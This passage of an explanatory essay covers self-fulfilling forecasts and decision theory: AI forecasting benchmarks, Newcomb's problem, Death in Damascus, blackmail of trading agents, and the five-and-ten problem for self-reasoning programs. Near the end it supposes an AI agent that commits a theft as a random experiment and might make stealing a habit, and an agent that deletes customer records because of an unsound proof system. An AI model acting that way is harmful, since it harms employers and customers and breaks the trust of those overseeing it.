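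The superforecasters last made forecasts for the test in 2024, on different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* explains that the comparison uses a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. The forecasting company Good Judgment criticises the comparison for this reason in *Not So Fast*. Some questions come from prediction markets, and for these the test gives entrants the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that by August no entrant, human or AI, had clearly done better than that price.

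Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought AI systems were still worse at these questions than top superforecasters, and wouldn't guess how the systems compared with an ordinary intelligent person.

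Conditional questions can also mislead when the condition and the outcome share a cause. Alexander's example is whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. The answer might be yes only because a bad economy helps them win. The institute is testing whether AI systems can separate causes from coincidences in a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

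"How will readers react if we publish 60%?" is a causal question of this kind. Both a publisher who wants a fixed point and Bengio's predictor have to answer it. High scores on ordinary questions therefore don't show that an AI system can forecast how people will behave once they have heard its forecast.

### What to publish

The newspaper with a forecast about the bank has four main choices:

| Choice | What the forecaster must estimate | Main cost |
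|---|---|---|
| Withhold the forecast | The chance of a run if readers hear nothing | Depositors get no warning |
| Publish a conditional forecast | The chance of a run under each condition | Readers have to judge which condition will hold |
| Publish a fixed point | How readers respond to each number | The editor may have to choose between 10% and 90% |
| Publish after the deadline | The chance of a run if readers hear nothing | Depositors can no longer use it |

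Withholding the forecast is easiest for the forecaster, since she doesn't need to know how depositors would respond to it. But the newspaper then has to keep the forecast secret, so it can't move its own money out of the bank if depositors might notice. The editor could show the forecast to a regulator instead, but then the forecaster has to allow for how the regulator might act on it.

A conditional forecast might give a 2% chance of a bank run if the central bank guarantees deposits and a 40% chance if it doesn't. The 2% figure is fairly safe to publish, because depositors with a guarantee have little reason to withdraw their money whatever they read. The 40% figure could frighten depositors without a guarantee into a run, so it has to be a fixed point, meaning that it stays accurate after they react to it. Only one of the two conditions will occur, so the forecast for the other can't be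 tested.

Readers can rely on a published fixed point if the forecaster has estimated their response to it well. If she hasn't, the newspaper may cause a run it didn't predict. The editor should avoid paying the forecaster by squared error, for the reasons above.

Publishing after the deadline, when readers can no longer change the result, protects the forecast but removes nearly all its practical value. A compromise is to forecast only the near future. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid-19 forecasters who limited their forecasts to periods too short for new public health measures to make much difference.

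Publishing forecasts after people have acted lets readers check the forecaster's record, provided she gave each forecast to someone independent beforehand. But that record covers only people who hadn't heard her forecasts. To learn how well she predicts people who have heard them, the newspaper must publish some forecasts while readers can still react.

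## Choosing when someone else has forecast your choice

A forecaster has to allow for an agent's response, and the agent can ask which response would serve it best. Philosophers have mostly discussed the agent's choice through Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969.

### Newcomb's problem

A man can see $1,000 in a glass box. Beside it is a closed box. He may take the closed box alone, or both. Yesterday a forecaster predicted his choice. She put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected him to take only that one, and left it empty if she expected him to take both. She has been right 99% of the time, and she can no longer change what is in the boxes.

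*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) sets out Nozick's two ways of reasoning about this choice, both of which seem valid. The first favours taking only the closed box, because people who do so usually find $1 million in it, while people who take both boxes usually find it empty. The second favours taking both, because the money is already in the closed box or it isn't, and taking both gives $1,000 more either way.

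Three decision theories differ over what the man should suppose about the forecast when he compares his options.

Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would cause. An agent who follows it can't change yesterday's forecast, so he gives the closed box the same chance of being full whichever option he considers.

Evidential decision theory ranks an agent's acts by how good it would be to learn that he had done them. Learning that he had taken only the closed box would be good news, because it would mean that the box is probably full.

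*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes the theory of the same name, which ranks the possible outputs of the agent's decision procedure. The forecaster made her forecast by working out what that procedure would do, so the agent supposes that if its output had been different, the forecast would have been different too.

If p is the chance that the closed box is full, the calculations are:

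| | Take one box | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | $1,000,000p | $1,000,000p + $1,000 |
| Evidential and functional | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Taking one box is better on the evidential and functional calculation whenever the forecaster's accuracy is above 50.05%, far below 99%.

Causal theorists know that they will probably end up poorer than people who take one box. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing functional decision theory, calls taking both boxes the rational choice because it guarantees an extra $1,000, and adds that most people who do so leave with only $1,000. Causal theorists explain this by saying that the forecaster gave people who take one box a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and gave people who take both a choice between nothing and $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the forecaster rewards people for what they will do, however they decide, so anyone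 could have had the better choice by being someone who predictably takes one box.

According to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of philosophers in a 2020 survey favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one. The two sides agree that anyone who can commit to taking only the closed box before the forecast should do so. Causal theorists accept this because the commitment would cause the forecaster to put the million in that box.

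A causal theorist might also take one box if the forecaster makes her forecasts by simulating him. He can't tell whether he is the real man or the simulation, and if he is the simulation, his choice does cause her to fill the box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer calculate in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) that if he thinks the two equally likely, taking one box is worth $499,500 more than taking both. They extend the idea to forecasters who don't run simulations, but show that it can fail when the forecast changes abruptly with the agent's probability of acting.

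### When the agent can see the forecast

In the usual version, the man can't see into the closed box, so he doesn't know the forecast. If both boxes are glass, he can see whether the million is there, so he knows the forecast before he chooses.

He can then be contrary by taking both boxes if the second is full and only one if it is empty. A forecaster who has promised to fill the second box exactly when he will take only one can't keep her promise. Since he takes only one exactly when she leaves the second empty, keeping it would again require P = not-P.

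She can get round this by changing the question. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) states the rule in a form that works for everyone: she fills the second box if and only if she predicts that he would take one box *upon seeing the million*. There are four ways he could respond to what he sees. If she is always right, the two rules have these results:

| If full, he takes | If empty, he takes | First rule: fill it if he will take one | Second rule: fill it if he would take one on seeing it full | He receives under the second rule |
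|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | Full | Full | $1,000,000 |
| One | Both | Full or empty | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Both | One | Impossible | Empty | $0 |
| Both | Both | Empty | Empty | $1,000 |

The contrary man, in the third row, does worst. He sees that the second box is empty, so he knows she expects him to take both boxes when it is full. He takes only the empty one, but this doesn't prove her wrong, because her forecast was about what he would do with a full box, which he never sees. To test it, someone would have to show a full box to a copy of him.

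The outcome depends heavily on which condition the forecaster chooses. If she filled the box whenever the contrary man would take only that box on seeing it *empty*, he would find a million dollars in it, take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000.

Under the second rule, causal and evidential theorists both take two boxes when they see a full box. The causal theorist reasons as before, except that he now knows he is choosing between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000. The evidential theorist can also see the million, so taking one box would give him no further evidence that it is there. A forecaster who understands this will rarely fill the box for either of them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an evidential theorist would pay for a blindfold, since he would take one box if he couldn't see inside.

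A functional decision theorist takes only the million-dollar box, even when he can see that it is full. He compares policies for responding to a full box, and includes the chance that the box would have been empty. If the forecaster is right 99% of the time and the theorist takes both boxes whenever the million is missing, a policy of taking only the full box is worth $990,010 on average, while a policy of taking both is worth $11,000. Many people find this advice hard to accept because he gives up $1,000 when he knows he would lose nothing by taking it.

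### Death in Damascus

In an old story, a man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo and finds Death there, because Death's appointment book already listed Aleppo. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper turned this story into a decision problem in 1978.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) works through a version in which surviving is worth $1,000 to the man and the journey costs $1. Death predicted yesterday which city the man would be in, and he has to go to that city. His predictions are always right, and he doesn't tell the man which city he predicted.

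Let q be the man's probability that he will stay in Damascus. Because Death is always right, q is also his probability that Death will be there. A causal theorist takes Death's location as settled, so he values the two options as follows:

- Staying: 1,000(1 − q)
- Fleeing: 1,000q − 1

If he is 90% sure he will stay, staying is worth $100 and fleeing is worth $899, so he decides to flee. But the surer he becomes that he will flee, the surer he becomes that Death is in Aleppo, and the better staying looks. Any confident forecast he makes of his own choice gives him a reason to do the other thing, as it did for the woman who wanted to surprise herself with her choice of holiday.

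The two values are equal when q is 0.5005. At that point, his forecast of himself gives him no reason to change his mind. Joyce and the philosopher Frank Arntzenius think a causal theorist's deliberation should end there. Joyce thinks the man may then go to either city, while Arntzenius thinks the theory settles only what the man should believe. The man will die in either city, and nearly half the time he will also have paid a dollar to go to Aleppo.

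Evidential and functional theorists both stay in Damascus. The evidential theorist notes that people who flee still die, and are a dollar poorer. The functional theorist reasons that if he had decided to flee, Death would have written "Aleppo". Causal theorists answer that whichever city the man chooses, he would have lived if he had gone to the other, because Death had already committed to a city.

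Death's perfect record depends on keeping his book closed. If the man could read "Aleppo" in it, he could stay at home and live.

Levinstein and Soares add a third option that sharpens the disagreement. The man can climb Mount Olympus, where dying is worth $500 to him after costs, because he gets to talk with the gods, and surviving is worth −$1. The journey to Aleppo is now free, so dying in either city is worth nothing and surviving is worth $1,000. Wherever Death is, at least one city would be better than Olympus, so a causal theorist never climbs. Evidential and functional theorists climb, meet Death at the top as forecast, and get the $500.

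### Tossing a coin

The man could try to escape by leaving the choice to chance. Levinstein and Soares discuss an example from the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which travel to Aleppo is free and a stranger offers to sell the man a coin for $1. Death can foresee whether he will buy it, but not how it will land. Buying the coin and obeying it gives him a 50% chance of living instead of certain death, so the purchase is worth $499.

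A causal theorist who reasons as before turns the coin down. He thinks there is at least a 50% chance that Death is in one of the two cities, so going to the other seems to be worth at least $500, and he can do that without paying for a coin. He knows he will die if he relies on his own choice, but he doesn't use that fact when he compares his options. Levinstein and Soares doubt that even committed causal theorists would really refuse.

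The coin helps only because Death can't predict it. If he could foresee that it would land heads, he would write "Aleppo" in his book, because heads sends the man there. In general, if Death predicts the toss correctly with probability a, the man survives with probability 1 − a.

Many computer programs make "random" choices by applying a fixed calculation to a number called a seed. The results look patternless, but anyone with the seed and the program can reproduce them. To stay unpredictable, an agent that chooses this way has to keep the seed secret or draw fresh randomness from somewhere the forecaster can't see.

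Even if an agent chooses by tossing a truly random coin, a forecaster may foresee the decision to toss it and change the prizes in response, as a seller of boxes might.

### An offer that loses money

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time.

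Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing $3, so it is worth 75 cents on average, and he loses an average of 25 cents per purchase. Over a thousand sales, the seller would make about $250.

A causal theorist may buy one anyway. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy the first box, the second box, or neither. He reasons as follows:

1. The first box contains money if she predicted the second or neither, so its chance is p₂ + p₀.
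2. The second box contains money if she predicted the first or neither, so its chance is p₁ + p₀.
3. The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two chances add up to at least 1.
4. At least one of the boxes therefore has a 50% chance or better of containing $3.
5. That box is worth at least $1.50 and costs $1, so he expects to gain at least 50 cents.

The buyer's mistake, if it is one, is to use the same probabilities after choosing a box as before. As soon as he has paid, he will agree with the seller that his box is probably empty.

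The seller can make money with any accuracy above 50%. If she is right 55% of the time, she could put $2.10 in each box instead of $3. The buyer still expects to gain at least 5 cents, but loses 5.5 cents on average. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program for playing rock-paper-scissors that had won 61% more rounds than it had lost, out of about 2.2 million.

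In a second version, the seller offers on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He has now lost 20 cents for certain, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

Evidential theorists buy nothing, because buying a box would be bad news about its contents. On Oesterheld and Conitzer's reading, functional theorists also buy nothing.

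### How causal theorists reply

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz rejects the reasoning that leads to a purchase. He thinks an option must still look best at the moment of choice, when the buyer knows which box he is about to take. Neither box passes this test, nor does walking away, because a buyer who was sure he would walk away would expect both boxes to contain $3. Schwarz concludes that the buyer should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer has an even chance of picking a full box and gains 50 cents on average, whereas the evidential theorist gains nothing.

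If the seller can foresee it, Schwarz accepts that there is no stable choice. He suggests that buying nothing is still intuitively better than buying a box, or that the rules of rationality may give no answer.

Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss the objection that a buyer could be unpredictable. They want a decision theory that a deterministic program could use, and a seller who has such a program's code can predict it perfectly. The seller can also guard against a buyer who tosses a coin to choose a box. If she sees him toss it, she can empty both boxes by remote control. Tossing the coin would then cause a loss, so even a causal decision theorist would pick a box himself.

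They consider several repairs. The buyer could accept that he has no single set of probabilities for what the boxes contain, and judge each option by the worst set he finds reasonable. He would then buy neither box, but would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Or he could follow whatever plan he would have committed to on Monday, which saves the 20 cents but doesn't help if the seller turns up on Tuesday without warning. *Avoiding Calvinist Decision Traps using Structural Causal Models* attributes the problem to the assumption that causes must come before their effects in time, and proposes a different account of causation for the theory to use.

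Schwarz's reply works well for a person with a good source of randomness. It is less useful to an engineer whose agent runs on code that other people can copy, because Schwarz finds no stable choice in that case. Oesterheld and Conitzer's example is therefore a strong reason against designing such an agent to treat its choice as independent of a good forecast, whatever the right theory is for people.

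### Blackmail by forecast

An agent that takes forecasts as evidence can lose money too. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine an AI agent that trades shares. It has heard a rumour about a company's chief executive, and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the rumour is true. She also has the agent's code and can predict perfectly what it will do. She sends it a message asking for $100 million, but only in one of two situations:

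- There is no scandal, and she predicts that the agent will pay.
- There is a scandal, and she predicts that the agent won't pay.

The message explains all this without revealing which situation the agent is in.

An evidential theorist pays, because paying is better news than refusing. Given that the message has arrived, paying means there is no scandal and the loss is $100 million, while refusing means there is a scandal and the loss is $150 million.

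A causal theorist refuses to pay, because the scandal has either happened or not and paying can't change that. A functional theorist also refuses. As Levinstein and Soares explain with a similar letter about termites, deciding to pay can affect whether the letter arrives but not whether the house has termites.

We can compare the two policies by working out what each costs before anyone knows whether a message will come.

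| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that pays | Message arrives, loses $100 million | No message, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Agent that refuses | No message, loses nothing | Message arrives, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

An agent that pays the researcher suffers from the scandal as often as one that doesn't, but it also loses $100 million almost every time there is no scandal. The researcher can get this money without lying to the agent or making a false forecast.

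An evidential theorist thinking in advance would want to commit to refusing, since a commitment made before the message arrives is not evidence of a scandal. After it arrives, refusing is evidence of one, so he changes his mind. Oesterheld and Conitzer list this kind of blackmail among the cases in which evidential theory recommends different choices at different times. They think an evidential theorist can defend such changes by pointing to the new information, but here the change leads him to pay the blackmailer.

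Causal theorists are open to a different kind of blackmail. In another example from Soares and Fallenstein, the researcher has written a computer virus that would cost her and the agent at least $150 million each. Once she releases it, only a payment of $100 million within a day will stop it. She will release it only if she is quite sure the agent will pay.

Once the virus is out, a causal theorist pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. Yudkowsky and Soares, who discuss a similar threat, say an evidential theorist would also pay. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. She also foresees that a functional theorist would refuse, so she does not target him.

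His policy of refusing is still much better if she misjudges 1% of agents, since those who refuse lose $1.5 million on average and those who pay lose $99 million. It looks less attractive for an agent she threatens by mistake, which has to lose $150 million when it could have paid $100 million. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the agent should refuse even then.

### The price of being predictable

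Despite these examples, an agent shouldn't always defy forecasters when it can. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a case, originally from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which defiance would be fatal. A driver finds a woman dying in the desert and offers her a lift to the city, on condition that she pays $1,000 when they get there. The driver can't make her pay, but can tell with 99% accuracy whether she will. Being left behind would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

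A passenger who gets the lift can infer the forecast, because the driver takes only people he expects to pay. A contrary woman would therefore refuse to pay on arrival, and the driver, knowing this, leaves her behind. He also leaves causal and evidential theorists behind. They don't mind being predictable, but once they are in the city, paying would neither cause anything good nor be evidence of anything good. A functional theorist would pay, so the driver gives them the lift.

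An agent that always does what people forecast would also get the lift, because the driver could say "You will pay me" and be right. But anyone could exploit this agent by forecasting that it will do what they want. A stranger could get its car by saying "You will give me your car."

An agent that always does the opposite of what it is told it will do is still vulnerable to the thief once he knows about the habit. He says "You will keep your car", and the agent gives it to him. Announced forecasts of this agent's choices can't come true, but anyone who understands the agent can use them to control what it does. An agent that ignores announcements avoids both tricks, but it is still vulnerable to the researcher with the virus, who only has to make a forecast, not announce it.

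An agent therefore does better to choose which forecasts to make true. It should be an agent that the driver expects to pay and the researcher expects to refuse. Functional theorists say their theory gives both answers because, in each case, the agent asks what the forecaster would have done if the agent had decided differently. They admit that they have no general method for answering that question. The agent has to suppose that a fixed calculation had a different result, which is like supposing that 2 + 2 equalled 5. This is a more serious problem when the agent can prove things about its own code.

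Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that no theory does best in every problem. A forecaster could give a million dollars to everyone who *would* take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and functional theorists would get nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares claim an advantage only in "fair" problems, where the result depends on what the agent does in the problem itself, but they haven't found a precise definition of fairness.

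Being reliable also helps only if the forecaster can recognise it. If the driver in the desert could only guess, he would pick up half of those who would pay and half of those who wouldn't. A woman who would pay would be no more likely to get a lift than one who wouldn't, and her honesty would cost her $500 on average. If the driver's accuracy rose to just 50.03%, paying would be the better policy.

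## Building an agent that can forecast its own choice

An agent can also be its own forecaster. A woman choosing between red and white wine may ask herself which she will have, and her answer becomes part of how she decides. She can't hide this forecast from herself until she has chosen, because she is the one making it. Philosophers disagree about whether she can hold such a forecast while still choosing. Researchers who design programs that reason about their own code have run into a similar difficulty.

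### Odds on your own choice

Wolfgang Spohn proposed in 1977 that a model of a decision should contain no probabilities for the acts the agent is choosing between. Isaac Levi's slogan for this idea was "deliberation crowds out prediction". *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) distinguishes a weak version from a strong one. On the weak version, a woman choosing between two wines must regard each as a serious possibility while she is choosing, so she can't be certain which she will order. On the strong version, she shouldn't assign a probability to ordering either wine, not even 50%. Other people may assign one, and so may she when she isn't deliberating.

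Levi argues from a bet that pays $10 if she orders red, the wine she prefers. She can buy the bet, order the wine she wanted anyway and collect the money, so she gains at any price below $10. If the highest price she would pay reveals her probability, she is certain that she will order red. But then white is no longer a serious possibility, so by the weak version it isn't an option. The same argument applies to every choice, so the only options left would be the ones it is rational to take, and a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that she can assign probabilities to her own choice.

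The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz objected that her probability depends on the bet she would accept by itself, not on the bet combined with a choice of wine. Levi replied that she could consider the bet by itself only if the wine order weren't up to her, in which case she wouldn't be deliberating.

A second bet shows that this method measures belief badly. Suppose red is worth $2 more to her than white. She would pay up to $8 for a bet that pays $10 if she orders *white*, because the winnings would make up for the worse wine. Offered separately, the two bets would give her a probability of 100% for red and 80% for white. The bets influence her choice instead of measuring her beliefs about it. Levi can conclude that she has no such probabilities, but she might equally have ones that we should measure in some other way.

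Levi's better argument is that these probabilities are useless to her. White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, illustrates it with someone deciding whether to get up. Suppose you think you will probably stay in bed, and you count this as a reason to get up. As the reason persuades you, staying in bed becomes less likely and the reason disappears. White accepts this argument, which agrees with Joyce's point that an act's likelihood isn't a reason for doing it.

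Spohn thought probably anyone would find it absurd to assign probabilities to things under their own control. Hájek disagrees in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. He points out that someone who is deliberating is uncertain what she will do, and that probability is our best theory of uncertainty. In the afternoon she may think she is 50% likely to have red wine that evening. If such probabilities were banned during deliberation, this one would vanish when she started to deliberate and return when she had decided, though the usual theory allows probabilities to change only in response to evidence. While deliberating, she can also judge that she is more likely to order red wine than to order red wine followed by port, and more likely to do either than to drink a shot of petrol.

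Hájek's strongest objection is that a ban on assigning probabilities to one's own choices also rules out probabilities for other events. He imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, when he believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he thinks there is a 30% chance that she will worry, he is committed to a 30% chance that he will go to Iraq. So if he can't assign a probability to going, he can't assign one to her worrying either. *Towards a Unified Belief Structure in Games with indeterminate probabilities* (2013) accepts a similar consequence for game theory. It uses Spohn's principle to argue that players can't begin with probabilities for the whole course of a game, since these would cover their own moves.

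An agent's probabilities for its own options matter most when someone has forecast its choice. In the story of the man fleeing from Death, Death's forecast is always right, so the man's probability of going to Aleppo is also his probability that Death will be there. If he can't assign a probability to his own choice, he can't assign one to Death's location either, and he needs that to decide where to go.

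Joyce gives a qualified defence of assigning probabilities to one's own choices. He holds that an agent can't deliberate to a decision without forming beliefs about what she will decide. These beliefs help cause the act, but they don't justify it.

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms in which an agent uses a forecast of her own choice to decide what to do. A woman facing Newcomb's problem starts with a probability q that she will take both boxes. She calculates which option looks better, moves q a little towards it, and calculates again. Her choice is evidence about the predictor's forecast, but the surer she is of what she will do, the less her choice can add to what she already knows. The gap between the chance of a full box if she takes one and the chance if she takes both therefore shrinks as q approaches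 0 or 1.

With the usual prizes, an evidential theorist prefers taking one box as long as that choice raises the probability that she gets the $1 million by more than 0.1 percentage points. Suppose, with invented figures, that this gap is 80 points when q, her probability of taking both boxes, is 50%, and that it shrinks in proportion to q(1 − q). If she starts at 50%, q falls to about 0.03% and stays there, so she almost certainly takes one box. If she starts above about 99.97%, q rises to 100% and she takes both. Huttegger changes one of Skyrms's assumptions and finds plausible models in which evidential deliberation leads to taking both boxes, as causal theorists recommend, but he finds that the two theories still conflict when the agent doubts that she will be fully effective in acting.

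Liu and Price explain why the ban has seemed so natural. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look at the sky, not into your own mind. Philosophers call this transparency. In the same way, a diner asked "Which wine will you have?" while she is choosing looks at the wine list and answers by making up her mind. They think the ban has a valid core and that some of the dispute comes from differences in terminology. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, also thinks Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the ban and the best argument for it.

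An agent needs probabilities for its own acts whenever its choice is evidence about what a forecaster has done. The uselessness argument is therefore a poor reason to design an agent without them, though it is a good reason not to treat the probability of an act as a reason for doing it.

### Planning around your own failings

Even if the ban is right, it covers only the choice someone is making now. White imagines that you would like to call your mother on Mother's Day. A kind conversation would be best, but you know from experience that you will probably say something hurtful if you call. White thinks it is arguably right not to call. The prediction is about a later choice, what to say, so you can use it to decide whether to call without the circularity that makes the prediction about getting up useless.

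An agent can also use a forecast of its own behaviour as an excuse. In another of White's examples, Pierre knows a friend's embarrassing secret and expects to give it away eventually, so he tells it now to impress the popular crowd. White proposes a rule against this kind of opportunism, under which Pierre may not use his expected disloyalty to gain something he would have to give up if he were loyal. He may still have a justification for telling the secret now if he would otherwise blurt it out when it would hurt his friend more.

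In *Prediction and Decision*, Pamela Hieronymi says she thinks a decision is pointless when the future doesn't depend on it, whether or not that future is certain. If a genetic condition gives you a 30% chance of a fatal illness and nothing you do affects that chance, the outcome is uncertain but there is nothing to decide. She rejects the view, held by some philosophers, that we predict and decide from two separate standpoints, so nobody can be certain of an act and decide on it from the same standpoint.

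Her opposite case is someone whose best friend confidently predicts that he will adopt a child. He trusts his friend completely, but he hasn't yet decided and doesn't see the reasons as clearly as she expects him to. As he works through them, he becomes surer that she was right. He must still make the decision, because predicting that he will adopt is not the same as choosing to. The friend's forecast is a fixed point, since he will still adopt the child after hearing it.

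This directly challenges Levi's weak version, on which a man certain that he will adopt no longer has refusal as an option. Hieronymi answers that deciding requires a question the man could settle with a yes or a no. It doesn't require him to take both futures seriously, just as settling whether two times two is four doesn't require anyone to consider that it might not be.

### The five-and-ten problem

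A program that reasons about its own code is an embedded forecaster, because it is part of the world it forecasts. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show what can go wrong with a very easy choice. An agent that wants only money chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note.

A common way to compare acts is to calculate what the agent can expect given each one. The probability of an outcome given an act is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the act. If the agent has worked out that it will take the $10, the probability that it takes the $5 is zero, so the calculation for the $5 means dividing zero by zero.

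An agent that reasons by proof avoids the division. Suppose it has its own code and the code of its surroundings, which pay out either $5 or $10, whichever it takes. It looks for a proof of a statement of the form "If the agent takes the $5 it gets x dollars, and if it takes the $10 it gets y dollars." If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though the $10 would pay more.

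The cause is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems that can express facts about their own proofs, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. Löb showed that such a system can prove "If S has a proof, then S is true" only for statements S that it can also prove outright.

Let S be the statement "If the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing."

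1. Suppose S has a proof that the agent's search will reach.
2. The agent finds it, and since 5 is more than 0, it takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It doesn't take the $10. In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever the part after "if" is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
5. So if S has a proof, S is true. The proof system can establish this itself, because steps 1 to 4 use only the two pieces of code.
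6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves S.
7. The agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent makes no logical mistake, and S is true. Because the agent never takes the $10, it never finds out what it would have received, and thinking longer doesn't help. Its belief that the $10 is worthless is self-fulfilling, like the rumour that ruined Merton's bank, though only the agent has to believe it.

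Some simple changes help only a little. For example, the agent could look for short proofs first and act on whatever it finds about the two notes. It would then take the $10, since the honest proof is very short. But if a programmer rewrote the surroundings in a more complicated way without changing the payouts, the honest proof would get longer while the spurious one stayed about the same length, so the agent would find the spurious one first.

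Adding some uncertainty often fails too. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. When it considers going right, it imagines itself damaged and facing the other problems that damage would cause, so it goes left. Soares and Fallenstein make the same point with an agent that takes the best action only when cosmic rays hit it. If it were taking the best action, it would pay a significant sum to have someone reset it.

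### Doing the opposite of what it proves

A better repair builds a contrary agent into the program. Before comparing the notes, the agent looks for a proof that it will take one of them. If it finds a proof that it will take the $5, it immediately takes the $10, and vice versa.

The agent never has to act on this rule if its proof system is sound, meaning that everything the system proves is true. If the system proved that the agent would take the $5, the agent would take the $10, and the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore can't forecast this agent's choice, for the same reason that no forecast fed to the two-light box can be right.

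The rule also gets rid of the spurious proof.

1. From the code of the surroundings, the system can prove that the agent gets $10 if it takes the $10.
2. Suppose it could also prove S, which includes the claim that the agent gets nothing if it takes the $10.
3. The agent can't get both $10 and nothing, so the system could prove that it won't take the $10 and will therefore take the $5.
4. The rule would then make it take the $10, and the system would have proved something false.
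5. A sound system can't do that, so S has no proof.

The same argument rules out every other false pair of prizes. The agent finds no proof that taking the $5 pays more, so it takes the $10.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a decision procedure that behaves this way without a separate rule. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and adopts the first policy it can prove would lead to the outcome it is considering. If it could prove that it wouldn't adopt some policy, it could also prove that the policy would lead to the best outcome, because anything follows from a false assumption, and so it would adopt that policy. They credit Tsvi Benson-Tilsen with the conclusion that, if the proof system is consistent, the procedure always picks the best policy for which it can prove an outcome.

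The repair makes a program meet the condition that Levi's weak version sets for a person, since every option remains possible as far as the agent can prove. The drawback is that the agent can't prove what it will do. An outsider who assumes that the proof system is sound can easily work out that the agent will take the $10.

A real program can search only for proofs up to some length. Suppose it checks proofs of up to 1,000 lines when applying the rule and up to 2,000 lines when comparing the notes. The rule would then miss a 1,500-line spurious proof, and that would cost the agent $5. If getting from any spurious proof to "The agent will take the $5" needs at most 50 more lines, the programmer can fix this by extending the rule's search to 2,050 lines. But anyone with more time can still run the program and prove which note it takes, so the rule only stops the agent itself from finding that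 proof. With no limit on length, the agent would need a device that could determine whether a proof exists, which no ordinary program can do in every case.

The rule is dangerous if the proof system is unsound, perhaps because of a programming error. An agent that proved it would never delete the customer records would then delete them. A developer who wants to guarantee that an agent won't do something should remove its ability to do it, rather than leave the act among the options the rule covers.

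The method also works only when an agent reasons about itself. Soares and Fallenstein consider a trivial program that always outputs "Low", although "High" would earn the most and "Low" the least. The program provably doesn't output "Medium", so anything follows from supposing that it does, and the procedure may recommend "Medium" as the best choice. When luck affects the result, there may also be no proof that a policy leads to any particular outcome.

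Most agents that deal with chance use probabilities instead of proofs, and an agent can be 99.9% sure it will take the $5 without having proved it. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule: if the agent is too sure of its action, it takes a different one. This forces it to explore, so it sometimes takes the $10 and learns what that pays. The agent must be unable to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about ordinary ones.

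An agent that learns by exploring can still draw the wrong conclusion when someone else is forecasting its behaviour. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. The agent may suffer no penalty for a theft it commits as a rare, random experiment, because the interviewer can't foresee it or doesn't think a single lapse worth punishing. If the agent concluded that stealing is worthwhile and made a habit of it, the interviewer would foresee this and refuse to hire it.

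### Choosing among forecasts that come true

An agent could also use its forecasts to choose. Garrabrant, Demski and others have developed this idea into fixed-point decision theory, or FixDT. Instead of starting with probabilities, the agent starts with a function b that takes any set of probabilities p it might adopt and gives the probabilities b(p) that would then be correct. This is the agent's own estimate of a response function, extended to everything its beliefs might affect. The agent then follows two rules:

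- It may adopt p only if b(p) = p, so that its beliefs don't refute themselves.
- If several sets of probabilities pass that test, it adopts the one with the highest expected value.

The theory requires b to be continuous, which guarantees at least one fixed point, as in the earlier proof.

Suppose an engineer wires a robot's motor to the robot's own forecast of whether the motor will run. If the robot gives this probability p, the motor runs with probability 3p² − 2p³, the same curve as for the singer and her three friends. The fixed points are again 0, 0.5 and 1. Running the motor takes the robot to its charger, which is worth 10, so the three forecasts are worth 0, 5 and 10. The robot therefore adopts the forecast that the motor will certainly run, and it does. The robot needs no separate command to start the motor, because an action is something in the world that follows its beliefs.

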